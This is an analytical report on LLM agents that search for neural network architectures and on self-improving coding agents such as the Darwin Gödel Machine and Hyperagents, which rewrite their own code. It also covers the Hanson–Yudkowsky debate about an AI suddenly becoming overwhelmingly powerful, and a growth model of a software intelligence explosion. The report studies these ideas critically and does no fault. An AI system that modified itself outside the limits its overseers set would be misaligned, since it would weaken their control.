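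The system then trains a small network with the new layer. If the run crashes, another agent reads the error log and repairs the code. A monitor stops runs that are more than twice as slow as the baseline or have a suspiciously low loss. Finally, a language model compares the result with those of closely related designs to work out which change helped, and stores its analysis for later rounds.

The ranking of designs depends on a score with three equal parts:

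score = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + judge's rating]

The function σ flattens large values, so one exceptional result cannot dominate. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as novelty, simplicity and efficiency. After about 900 experiments, the first two parts had levelled off and the judge's rating had more influence. Xu and colleagues point out that this rating kept rising, but the rise is weak evidence of better architectures, because the search was selecting for high ratings.

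The researchers tested the designs at three sizes. The table estimates the compute per run with the 6ND rule.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per run | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | about 150 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 |

In the first stage, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Roughly 150 of them went on to the second stage, and Xu and colleagues call 105 of those state of the art. All 105 had a lower loss than Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, but the difference ranged from 0.0075 to 0.077 on a loss of about 3.48. "State of the art" here means better than other linear designs in this test, which did not include an ordinary transformer.

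The number of these designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which the researchers take as a sign that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But each design only had to beat a fixed baseline, not the best design found before it. Many of the 105 designs are also variations on the same idea, which is to use several parallel paths with gates that control how much each path contributes.

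### Whether ASI-ARCH's gains hold up

The main result comes from the final test. The table gives average accuracy, as a percentage, on eight tests that the search had used and six that it had not, as well as perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Tests used in the search | New tests | All 14 tests | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
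| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

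FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, and Mamba2, the best human-designed network in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. The claim of a gain nearly three times as large comes from dividing these two numbers. Because 0.34 is small, the ratio is sensitive to small changes in Mamba2's score. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with models of similar size, average accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between random seeds. If Mamba2's score changed by that much, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 7. The 0.97-point gain itself is probably too large to be just noise.

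Scores on individual tests can vary much more. Gated DeltaNet scored below the older DeltaNet, and most of that difference came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Selection among so many trials probably inflated the gain. About 89% of FusionGatedFIRNet's advantage over DeltaNet came from the eight tests that the search had used. On the six new tests, its advantage was only 0.25 points. The five finalists averaged 0.77 points above DeltaNet on the old tests and 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the positive result on the new tests rules out overfitting. It does suggest that some of the improvement generalizes, but the drop is what we would expect if part of the original gain came from selection. Perplexity is better evidence for the designs, since all five had lower perplexity on WikiText than all three baselines, although HierGateNet beat Mamba2 by only 0.01.

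The advantage also shrank between the first two sizes. FusionGatedFIRNet's loss was 0.145 below Gated DeltaNet's at 20 million parameters and 0.072 below it at 340 million. ContentSharpRouter started with a larger advantage, which fell from 0.255 to 0.054. Both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger models had far fewer tokens per parameter and the figures do not give a clean scaling trend. They do show that the size of a gain at 20 million parameters is a poor predictor of its size in a larger model.

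Xu and colleagues trained the models on the same number of tokens, but the new designs take longer to process each token. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet trained on 5,063 tokens per second and the five finalists on 3,426 to 4,168. DeltaNet could therefore train on 21–48% more tokens than a finalist in the same time. The finalists also needed 42–99% more memory and processed prompts at little more than half DeltaNet's speed.

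The extra text could lower the loss as much as the new architecture does. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, training on 21–48% more tokens would lower the loss of the 340-million-parameter DeltaNet by about 0.07 to 0.13. FusionGatedFIRNet's loss was 0.10 lower than DeltaNet's at that size. This comparison is rough because the formula comes from transformers trained on other text and the speeds come from the larger models. Better kernels could also make the new designs faster, and the researchers list this as future work.

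The baselines might also have improved with tuning. Xu and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and kept only designs that did well with it, which gives the winners an advantage over networks whose inventors chose other settings. But using one training recipe also means that nearly all of the measured gain comes from architecture. The agent could rewrite the attention layer but not the model's configuration.

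Some of what ASI-ARCH found also helped other linear designs. Its language models turned patterns in the 105 designs into rules and applied them to three other types of network, each with 340 million parameters. The best versions improved Mamba2 by 0.35 points, HGRN2 by 0.14 and GLA by 2.05. GLA had the most room to improve, and even its new version (47.60) scored below the unmodified Mamba2 (47.84).

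The search depended heavily on published work. A language model traced 49% of the components in the 105 designs to the knowledge base, 45% to the analysis of earlier experiments and 7% to original ideas. The best designs mostly used gates and convolutions, both long-established techniques. A knowledge base that GPT-5.5 compiled worked about as well as the one humans compiled over the first 120 results.

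Two new runs of the search, with the same settings and 120 results each, reached best scores of 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. This is evidence that the search reliably improves its own score, but not that the gain at 1.3 billion parameters is repeatable. The comparison with OpenEvolve also doesn't show how much the feedback from earlier experiments contributes. A closer equivalent of the random-search test would have the same language model write designs without seeing earlier results.

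### AgentNAS: separating design from tuning

In ASI-ARCH, a language model decides every change. In AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, a language model designs an initial network and alternatives for its parts, and a conventional search then looks for the best combination. The language model also chooses the training recipe, so the researchers tested how much of the improvement came from the recipe alone.

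They took the first architecture that the language model proposed for each of six tasks. In one version, the model had 160 attempts to tune the recipe while the architecture stayed fixed. In the other, it could change both. The table gives test error, and its last column shows the improvement from tuning alone as a share of the improvement from changing both.

| Task | First design | Recipe tuned | Both changed | Tuning alone |
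|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (distorted images) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 45.1% | 28% |
| CIFARTile (tiled images) | 69.6% | 57.2% | 11.2% | 21% |
| Chesseract (chess positions) | 44.6% | 40.9% | 33.8% | 34% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 13.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% | 64% |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 18% |
| Language | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.85% | – |

On five tasks, changing the architecture improved results beyond what tuning had achieved, usually by a lot. On Language, the first design was already the best on the test data, and the search ended with a worse one because it relied on a misleading validation score.

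These shares depend on the starting point, because a first design better suited to the task would have left less room for architectural improvement. The training recipe also mattered a great deal for the finished networks. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their final Spherical network with the recipe of einspace, an earlier search method, its error rose from 38.7% to 58.8%, which was still below the 66.4% error of einspace's own network.

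In single runs on 17 tasks, AgentNAS had the best result on 11. When the researchers repeated six of the tasks with ten random seeds, the conventional search significantly improved the language model's design on three. The 38.7% on Spherical was one of the best of the ten runs, which averaged 45.2%.

Random search did as well as evolution in the search spaces that the language model designed, with each winning on three tasks. The choice of space mattered more than the search method. On CIFARTile, 160 random candidates from AgentNAS's space gave an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 from einspace's gave 69.1%. The language model therefore decided which architectures the search could try, which earlier experiments had found to be the most important part of the work. Weaker models did this less reliably. Qwen3.6 produced good first designs but sometimes supplied faulty alternatives, and on five of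 the six tasks the search made its designs worse.

These experiments don't show whether the designs would transfer to larger models. Every candidate had to fit on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and none of the tasks involved generating text.

### One agent over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that tried to improve an unusual vision transformer over about 100 experiments and 2,400 GPU-hours. The transformer compares channels (the different features a network computes) instead of positions in the image. The agent changed one thing at a time and kept a change only if accuracy improved.

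On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The table groups the accepted changes by type.

| Change | Gain in points | Share of total | Share without the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward sublayer | 21.41 | 80% | – |
| Other architectural changes | 1.72 | 6% | 31% |
| Learning rate, warm-up and image augmentation | 2.58 | 10% | 47% |
| Extra training targets for inner layers | 0.74 | 3% | 13% |
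| Other | 0.47 | 2% | 9% |

By this count, about 86% of the gain was architectural, but nearly all of that came from the agent's first experiment, which added a feedforward sublayer, a standard part of transformers that the starting design lacked. Among the later changes, tuning contributed more than architecture. The network also grew from 1.7 million parameters to 5.8 million, so some of the improvement may have come from its size.

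Progress slowed after the first 13 experiments, and only 6 of the next 29 succeeded. The researchers then let the agent search the literature and encouraged it to change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and progress resumed. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped.

Some training choices did not transfer to a larger network and a harder dataset. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, reduced accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing and randomly skipping layers also had opposite effects on the two datasets. The agent did not recheck its earlier choices until a person told it to retune the training recipe.

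On ImageNet, the agent tried 18 changes and kept two. Accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%, while the network grew by 20%, from 22.2 to 26.6 million parameters. A gain of 0.26 points from a larger network is little evidence of a better architecture. The team did not run the longer training that would have tested the new network further.

In its notes, the agent recommended moving to a fundamentally different operation, but it usually proposed another small variation on its best design. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mainly to the rule of keeping only immediate improvements, which discourages changes that improve results only after several steps. They studied one agent on one problem, so another agent or rule might produce a different pattern.

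### Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch gives an agent the code for training a small language model and lets it change almost any part of it. According to Garry's List, a technology site, each experiment runs for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The score is the number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of text, so models with different tokenizers and architectures can be compared.

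In one run, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. The first two tuned training settings. The agent halved the batch size, which allowed more steps within the five-minute training limit, and lengthened the final period in which the learning rate falls. Two changes are too few to estimate architecture's share of the total, but they show how a short time limit can favor particular choices. A smaller batch may be less attractive when training lasts a month.

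In a longer run, the agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments over two days. Fortune (2026) reports that applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model cut its training time by 11%. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, the agent found the changes on a 12-layer model, and all of them also helped a 24-layer model. This is better evidence of transfer than the vision experiment, but both models were small, and doubling the depth is a modest test. Frontier training runs use millions of times more compute than these experiments.

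AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also has language models write programs and keeps the ones that perform best. It contributed to training Gemini, Google's main language model, by producing faster kernels, without changing the model's architecture.

Kernels suit this kind of search because each candidate is quick to check. A program can compare a kernel's output with the correct answer and time the kernel on the same chips and matrix sizes that the large model uses, so researchers don't need to extrapolate. To test an architecture, they have to train a network and then still guess how the architecture will behave at a larger scale.

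### Research questions without a score

All these systems had a metric to improve. But a researcher who wants to know why one architecture scales better than another must first decide what to measure and what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tests agents on this kind of work. The agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the agents' answer.

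The test covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions.

The evidence comes from only two cases, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. Still, it fits the other experiments. Agents can write the code for an architecture, train it and fix its errors, as ASI-ARCH did more than a thousand times. In each of the successful searches, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

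### Keeping records and comparing architectures

As agents make it easier to propose architectures, testing them consistently becomes more important. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) introduced a public platform for this purpose. A contributor first posts the proposed change, the baseline and the test plan. The results then go to public review along with the code, training logs and failed trials. Readers can see how many attempts came before a success, which they need to know to judge whether a small gain might be luck.

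In the first phase, contributors train the new design and the baseline on the same data at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, then fit a scaling law to each. They can reuse the baseline's model sizes and training settings, or run a wider search if the new architecture is very different. Reusing the settings saves compute but may put an unusual design at a disadvantage. In the second phase, they train models with one billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens and test their abilities directly.

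The platform's baselines follow the designs of two recent language models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3. Qwen3.5 uses three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention, so the kind of improvements to linear attention that ASI-ARCH looks for could matter in practice. Wang and colleagues found that their fitted laws predicted loss to within 0.5% for runs with up to about ten times more compute. Errors rose to as much as 1.7% for models trained on far more text per parameter.

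Their experiments also show how much tuning can affect a comparison. They trained the one-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model 11 times, changing only the learning rate and batch size, and its average test score ranged from 26.9 to 28.0. That 1.1-point spread is larger than the 0.97 points by which ASI-ARCH's best design beat DeltaNet, though the tests were different. The learning rate that gave the lowest loss was about 3.6 times higher than the scaling law had predicted, so the scaling law was a poor substitute for tuning.

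Thorough tuning takes a lot of compute. The full search for Qwen3.5's settings took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 11 times the 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP needed for a single run with the chosen settings. As with the retrained ResNets, a comparison between two networks can mislead unless both are equally well tuned.

ArchSpace could show whether the advantage of ASI-ARCH's designs keeps shrinking as compute grows, which is the main open question about them. Testing the designs at its five compute budgets would reveal the trend, and the final test at 1.3 billion parameters used only slightly more compute than the largest budget. But the platform compares designs by FLOP, so contributors would also need to measure training time and memory, where ASI-ARCH's finalists did worse than DeltaNet.

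## Is architecture search a separate kind of self-improvement or a form of learning?

ASI-ARCH tested more than a thousand new network designs, but the language models that wrote them did not change during the search. Some people would call that search a small step towards AI that improves itself, while others would call it ordinary machine learning applied to an unusual problem.

### The case for calling it learning

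In training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights, measures the error and adjusts them again. Architecture search does much the same with layers and connections. In Zoph and Le's search, the controller that generated the architectures was a neural network, and its designs improved only because its weights changed. DARTS removes most of the remaining difference by using gradient descent to set both the weights and the numbers that describe the architecture.

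Some architectural choices can be written as choices of weights. In a network with shortcut connections, each layer adds its output to its input. If training sets the output weights of 8 layers in a 16-layer network to zero, those layers add nothing, and the network computes the same function as an 8-layer network. Weight training could therefore have reached the smaller design without a separate search.

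When a language model agent writes a new attention layer, it draws on knowledge of code and published research that it got mostly from training. The same model can write a kernel or a data filter. Designing networks is therefore one more use of a general skill, and agents should get better at it as they get better at programming and research.

### The case for calling it separate

Training can switch off 8 of a network's 16 layers, but the network still uses compute to run them, and training cannot add another 16. It also cannot replace an LSTM's recurrence with attention, a difference that matters more as compute grows. Unlike new weights, which improve one model, such a change in architecture affects how much every later model gains from extra compute.

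Developers can also easily reuse an architecture when they train a larger model from scratch, even though they discard the old weights. If the new model then helps design networks, a better architecture may have made it better at designing them.

Other parts of the training process have most of these properties too. Developers can reuse the Muon optimizer, a filtered dataset or a faster kernel in later models, and any of them could help produce a better designer. The argument therefore supports distinguishing a model's weights from everything that goes into producing them, but architecture is only one of the things that produce them.

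### Three tests

The disagreement is easier to settle as three narrower questions:

- Does the search change something that weight training cannot?
- Does its product become the searcher, or improve it?
- Does each round make the next one more productive?

Weight training cannot match some architectural changes at all, but it can match most of them with enough compute. A model with a fixed table of 2,048 positions cannot use a fact that appeared 3,000 tokens earlier, however long it trains. Most architectural gains, though, are compute-equivalent gains, which by definition more compute could also have achieved. If Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines hold, an LSTM would need about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match an early transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly that much compute, so the run would be expensive but possible.

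*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly holds that a cheaper way of training is not enough evidence that a system has gained a new ability. But in practice, a 350-fold saving can determine whether anyone trains the model at all.

A program can also improve itself without starting a lasting process of improvement. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). If the compiler processes its own code, it might become 50% faster, but the improved compiler would find nothing more to improve on a second pass.

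Rising productivity is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because any search that keeps its best results tends to make progress even if the searcher never changes. A proper test gives the original and improved searchers the same starting point and budget. Even if the improved searcher does better, that doesn't mean progress is accelerating. Suppose the first ten rounds add 10 points to a score, and in the next ten the original searcher would add 2 points while the improved one adds 3. Self-improvement has helped, but progress has slowed because the easiest improvements have already been found.

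### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design called the Gödel machine, which would satisfy the first two tests by construction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as containing a program that searches for mathematical proofs. Once that program proves that a change to the code would increase the machine's expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goal, the machine makes the change. It can change any of its software, including the proof searcher.

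The proof protects the machine from harmful changes if its assumptions about itself and the world are correct. But the requirement is so strict that the machine might never change anything useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, for most changes to an AI system, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setup and hinder it in another, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

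### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent can rewrite only the Python code.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its own performance on coding tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then takes the tests and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

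An agent can stay in the archive without outperforming its parent, because a feature that brings no immediate benefit may lead to a better one later. Safdar and Saadeldin's vision agent, by contrast, kept only immediate improvements.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. Selecting the best of so many agents may have inflated the final scores a little, as it probably did for ASI-ARCH, but is unlikely to explain a 30-point rise.

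Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. It did worse than the full system, which is evidence that the modified agents had become better at making modifications. A version without the archive, in which each agent built on the most recent one, also did worse.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a self-improving agent that does not change its network's architecture. The researchers say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training code and train a new language model, but the researchers did not attempt this because of the compute and complexity involved. The agents also could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which people wrote.

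### Improving the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding tests to measure skill at both solving programming tasks and rewriting an agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this would fail in most other fields, because an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

They also point out that agents in the older system could not alter the handwritten procedure that turned test results into an instruction for the next change. In the new system, one editable program contains both a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. The meta agent can therefore rewrite itself.

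The new system improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots, and it significantly outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks. As it improved, it developed a persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions.

Another experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether productivity rises. The researchers took programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They were still significantly effective. When the researchers separated the programs' two parts, they found that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The programs had apparently learned something general about how to improve an agent.

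Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. They kept the language models, tasks and evaluation methods fixed, and in the main experiments people also wrote the rule for choosing parents. A better meta agent might still run out of useful changes when it can alter only the code around an unchanged model.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, tries to select directly for future productivity. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, so an agent gets credit for its descendants' results as well as its own score. This addresses a weakness of selecting by test scores, because the best programmer in the archive may not be the agent whose changes lead to the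 most improvement in later generations.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the three tests to four systems from earlier sections and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| System | Changes something that weight training cannot? | Product becomes or improves the searcher? | Each round makes the next more productive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | Yes: layers, filters and connections | No | Only through learning: the controller makes better proposals, but its learning rule stays the same |
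| DARTS | Partly: gradient descent chooses among operations that people listed | No | Not shown |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes: program code, including kernels | Indirectly: its kernels help to train Gemini, and Gemini models write its programs | Not shown |
| ASI-ARCH | Yes: new attention layers | No | Not shown: it learns from its records, but discoveries rose only in proportion to experiments |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes: the agent's tools and procedures, though not its network | Yes | Partly: modified agents make better changes than the original, but acceleration is not shown |

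No system in the table demonstrates recursive self-improvement through architecture. Three systems search for architectures but don't improve the searcher, and the one that clearly improves its searcher does so without changing architecture. AlphaEvolve comes closest, but its search contributes to the searcher through kernels rather than architecture.

Zoph and Le's search shows why it could be hard to use the results of an architecture search to improve the system that does the searching. Since the controller was a recurrent network, they could have rebuilt it with the recurrent cell they found and searched again. But the search had selected that cell for predicting English text, and it might have been no better at describing image classifiers.

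Language models make the problem less severe because one network can both predict text and write code for new networks. But ASI-ARCH's largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small for a model that has to write and debug research code. For the search to improve the system that runs it, someone would have to use a discovered design in a model large enough to run the next search.

### Architecture against accumulated knowledge

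The idea of a runaway self-improvement loop is older than architecture search. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument rests on general skill at design, so it applies whether the improvements are to architecture, hardware or anything else.

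Yudkowsky gave architecture a much larger role in 2008. Natural selection built the human brain, and people used their brains to develop science and technology, but they could not rewrite the brain's circuits. An AI might be able to rewrite its own. Suppose programmers ask an AI to find a better algorithm for storing memories than X, which the AI itself uses. It can solve this like any other problem and then install the answer in its own code. Yudkowsky thought this was different in kind from inventing agriculture or science, because the result changes the process that does the thinking.

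Yudkowsky did not think that fast progress would follow automatically. He also discussed Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to solve problems and could modify those rules. It made some useful changes to itself and then found no more. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall in this way or to accelerate far beyond human speed, with only a narrow range of possibilities in between.

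Hanson drew a different lesson from Eurisko, the same one as Lenat, who had concluded that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat's next project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable and noted that if architecture was overrated, a sudden takeoff driven by architecture was less plausible.

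Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He argued that if someone replaced all its English words with random symbols, the system could do little beyond some simple mathematics and logic. Hanson answered that the same replacement would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge that conversation requires.

By 2011, Hanson thought the dispute came down to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights about the architecture of thinking were. If there were several big ones, an AI project that found the first might use it to find the rest before anyone else. He doubted this because most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and because older AI researchers thought that supposedly new architectures mostly rearranged old ones. He also thought that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap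 enough to use existing methods more vigorously.

He argued that a mind is like a city. A city works well when people get thousands of interdependent details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one new city vastly better than all the others.

Yudkowsky cited the difference between people and chimpanzees as part of his evidence for big insights. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do science and chimpanzees cannot. This suggested to him that modest changes in design can have enormous effects. Hanson attributed the difference to culture. In his view, language let people accumulate and share discoveries, and this advantage would have been small until there was enough culture to pass on.

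According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

### How the debate looks now

Hanson was wrong about Cyc, since today's language models do not depend on handwritten facts. His broader claim has held up better, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text and developers made much of their progress by training similar designs with more compute.

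The transformer is harder to classify. It accounts for a large share of the estimated algorithmic gain, so it looks like one of the powerful architectural insights that Hanson considered rare. But people discovered and published it, competing laboratories adopted it, and most of its benefit appeared only as those laboratories spent more on compute. No single project used it to find a series of further insights before its rivals could catch up.

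Yudkowsky has since changed part of his view. In a 2021 discussion that MIRI published, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems". He was also surprised by how fast those systems improved with more compute. He still thought events had favored his side of the debate, because capabilities had grown even more easily than he had argued.

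The change matters for architecture search because it weakens the link between rapid progress and self-modification. Yudkowsky could now imagine developers scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He also found it more plausible that AI would stay at that level for a while before a runaway process began. He still expected that an AI well above human intelligence in every respect could find many improvements to its own code.

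### Architecture search as one part of a larger process

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms", proposed combining searches for architectures and learning algorithms with automatic generation of environments to learn in. He argued that all three together should produce general AI, and that this might be the fastest route. Clune later worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*.

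Clune's scheme partly supports both views. He calls the first pillar "meta-learning architectures", so he treats architecture search as learning at a higher level. But he lists it separately from the search for learning algorithms, because progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. An excellent network would still need a training method and something worthwhile to learn.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* in the same year. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into AI systems, but that general methods that use more computation eventually do better. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale this way.

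So far, computation has improved AI mainly through learning within a fairly simple design that people chose. People designed the transformer, and laboratories then used most of their compute to train larger versions of it. The early architecture searches also relied on good ideas that people had built into the search space. This record favors reading the essay as an argument for using computation to learn, though it can also be read as an argument for automated architecture search, which replaces human design with computation.

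In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler argues that recursive improvement is already happening across AI research, rather than inside a single AI that rewrites itself. He thinks it happens as specialized tools automate routine tasks and help people build better tools. One of his examples is automatic differentiation. Researchers once worked out the gradients for each type of network by hand, until software such as Theano automated this work and opened the field to many more people.

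Architecture search and kernel generation are two tools among many in this account. They can also support each other. A search may find a good version of a new idea, and a faster kernel may then make it practical at large scale, as FlashAttention did for attention over long texts. Drexler expects relieving any one bottleneck to bring only incremental progress. For example, if architecture work takes a tenth of a laboratory's research time, agents that did it instantly would speed up research by only about 11%.

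Drexler's view treats the whole system of researchers and models as the searcher. ASI-ARCH did not improve itself, but if its designs helped a laboratory train a better coding model, and researchers used that model to run the next search, the system would have improved its own ability to search. This makes the second test easier to pass but doesn't change the difficulty of the third.

Hanson had described how Douglas Engelbart led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools to help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that this is because effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argues that the loop of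 tools improving tools was too weak, because a better tool left the minds of the people using it unchanged.

### What the two views predict

The dispute is partly about what the word "learning" means. Both sides can agree that architecture search uses feedback, that its results stay fixed while the weights train, and that people can reuse those results in later models. Whether they call it learning depends on which of these facts they think matters most. Hanson similarly said in 2008 that one can describe the same development as entirely new or as another example of something familiar.

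The views differ on how quickly automated architecture work should advance compared with work on data or kernels. If designing networks is one more task for a general agent, progress should be fastest where results are easiest to check, so kernels should advance first and architecture last. Kernels are the quickest to test. Small models are a fairly good guide to data filters but a less reliable one to architectures, as the Evolved Transformer's poor results at larger sizes showed.

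The evidence mostly fits that order, since AlphaEvolve's kernels are already used in Gemini's training and no agent-designed architecture has a comparable record. AgentNAS is a partial exception because it gained a lot from changing architectures. However, its tasks were small, and some had unusual inputs that standard networks are poorly suited to. A fair comparison would require giving the same agent equal budgets to improve architecture, data, training recipe and kernels, then retesting the results with 10 to 100 times more compute.

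If architecture is a separate mechanism, its advantage may be that it occasionally produces large gains. The gain from a steeper scaling law has no fixed limit, whereas faster kernels can raise hardware utilization only to 100%. If so, an automated search should eventually find a design whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did. The searches described so far have not shown such a design at large scale, though ArchSpace's scaling-law comparisons could detect one.

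The views also predict different results when the model that designs networks is itself given a new architecture. Researchers could train two language models on the same data with the same compute, one with a standard architecture and one with an improved design. They could then train a third, with the standard architecture and enough extra compute to match the improved model on other tasks, and have all three design networks on an equal budget. If the improved model did no better than the third, its architecture would be substituting for compute. If it did better, its architecture would be contributing something specific to designing networks, which the strongest version of the separate-mechanism view requires.

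## Whether design improvements can compound when hardware is fixed

A better architecture could lead to further improvements even if it only saves compute. If a new design halves the compute a model needs to run, a laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and they may find the next saving sooner. But each saving is usually harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

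### The growth model

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers now running need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and later doublings can be faster still.

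The standard growth model makes the same argument with two formulas, where S is the level of software and R is all the research done so far:

S ∝ R^r

dR/dt ∝ S

In the first formula, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the software level S r times. In the second, fully automated research on fixed hardware proceeds at a rate proportional to S. A capability improvement counts as a doubling of S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

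To double S, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. Twice as many researchers do the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Research for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time to improve 32× | Time to improve 1,024× |
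|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

The threshold is r = 1. Above it, the formulas give infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about nine months at r = 1.2. Real progress would slow before then, because r must fall as software approaches the limit of what the hardware can do, though nobody knows how far away that limit is. Below the threshold, progress can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r = 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, software would double about 30 times in the first year.

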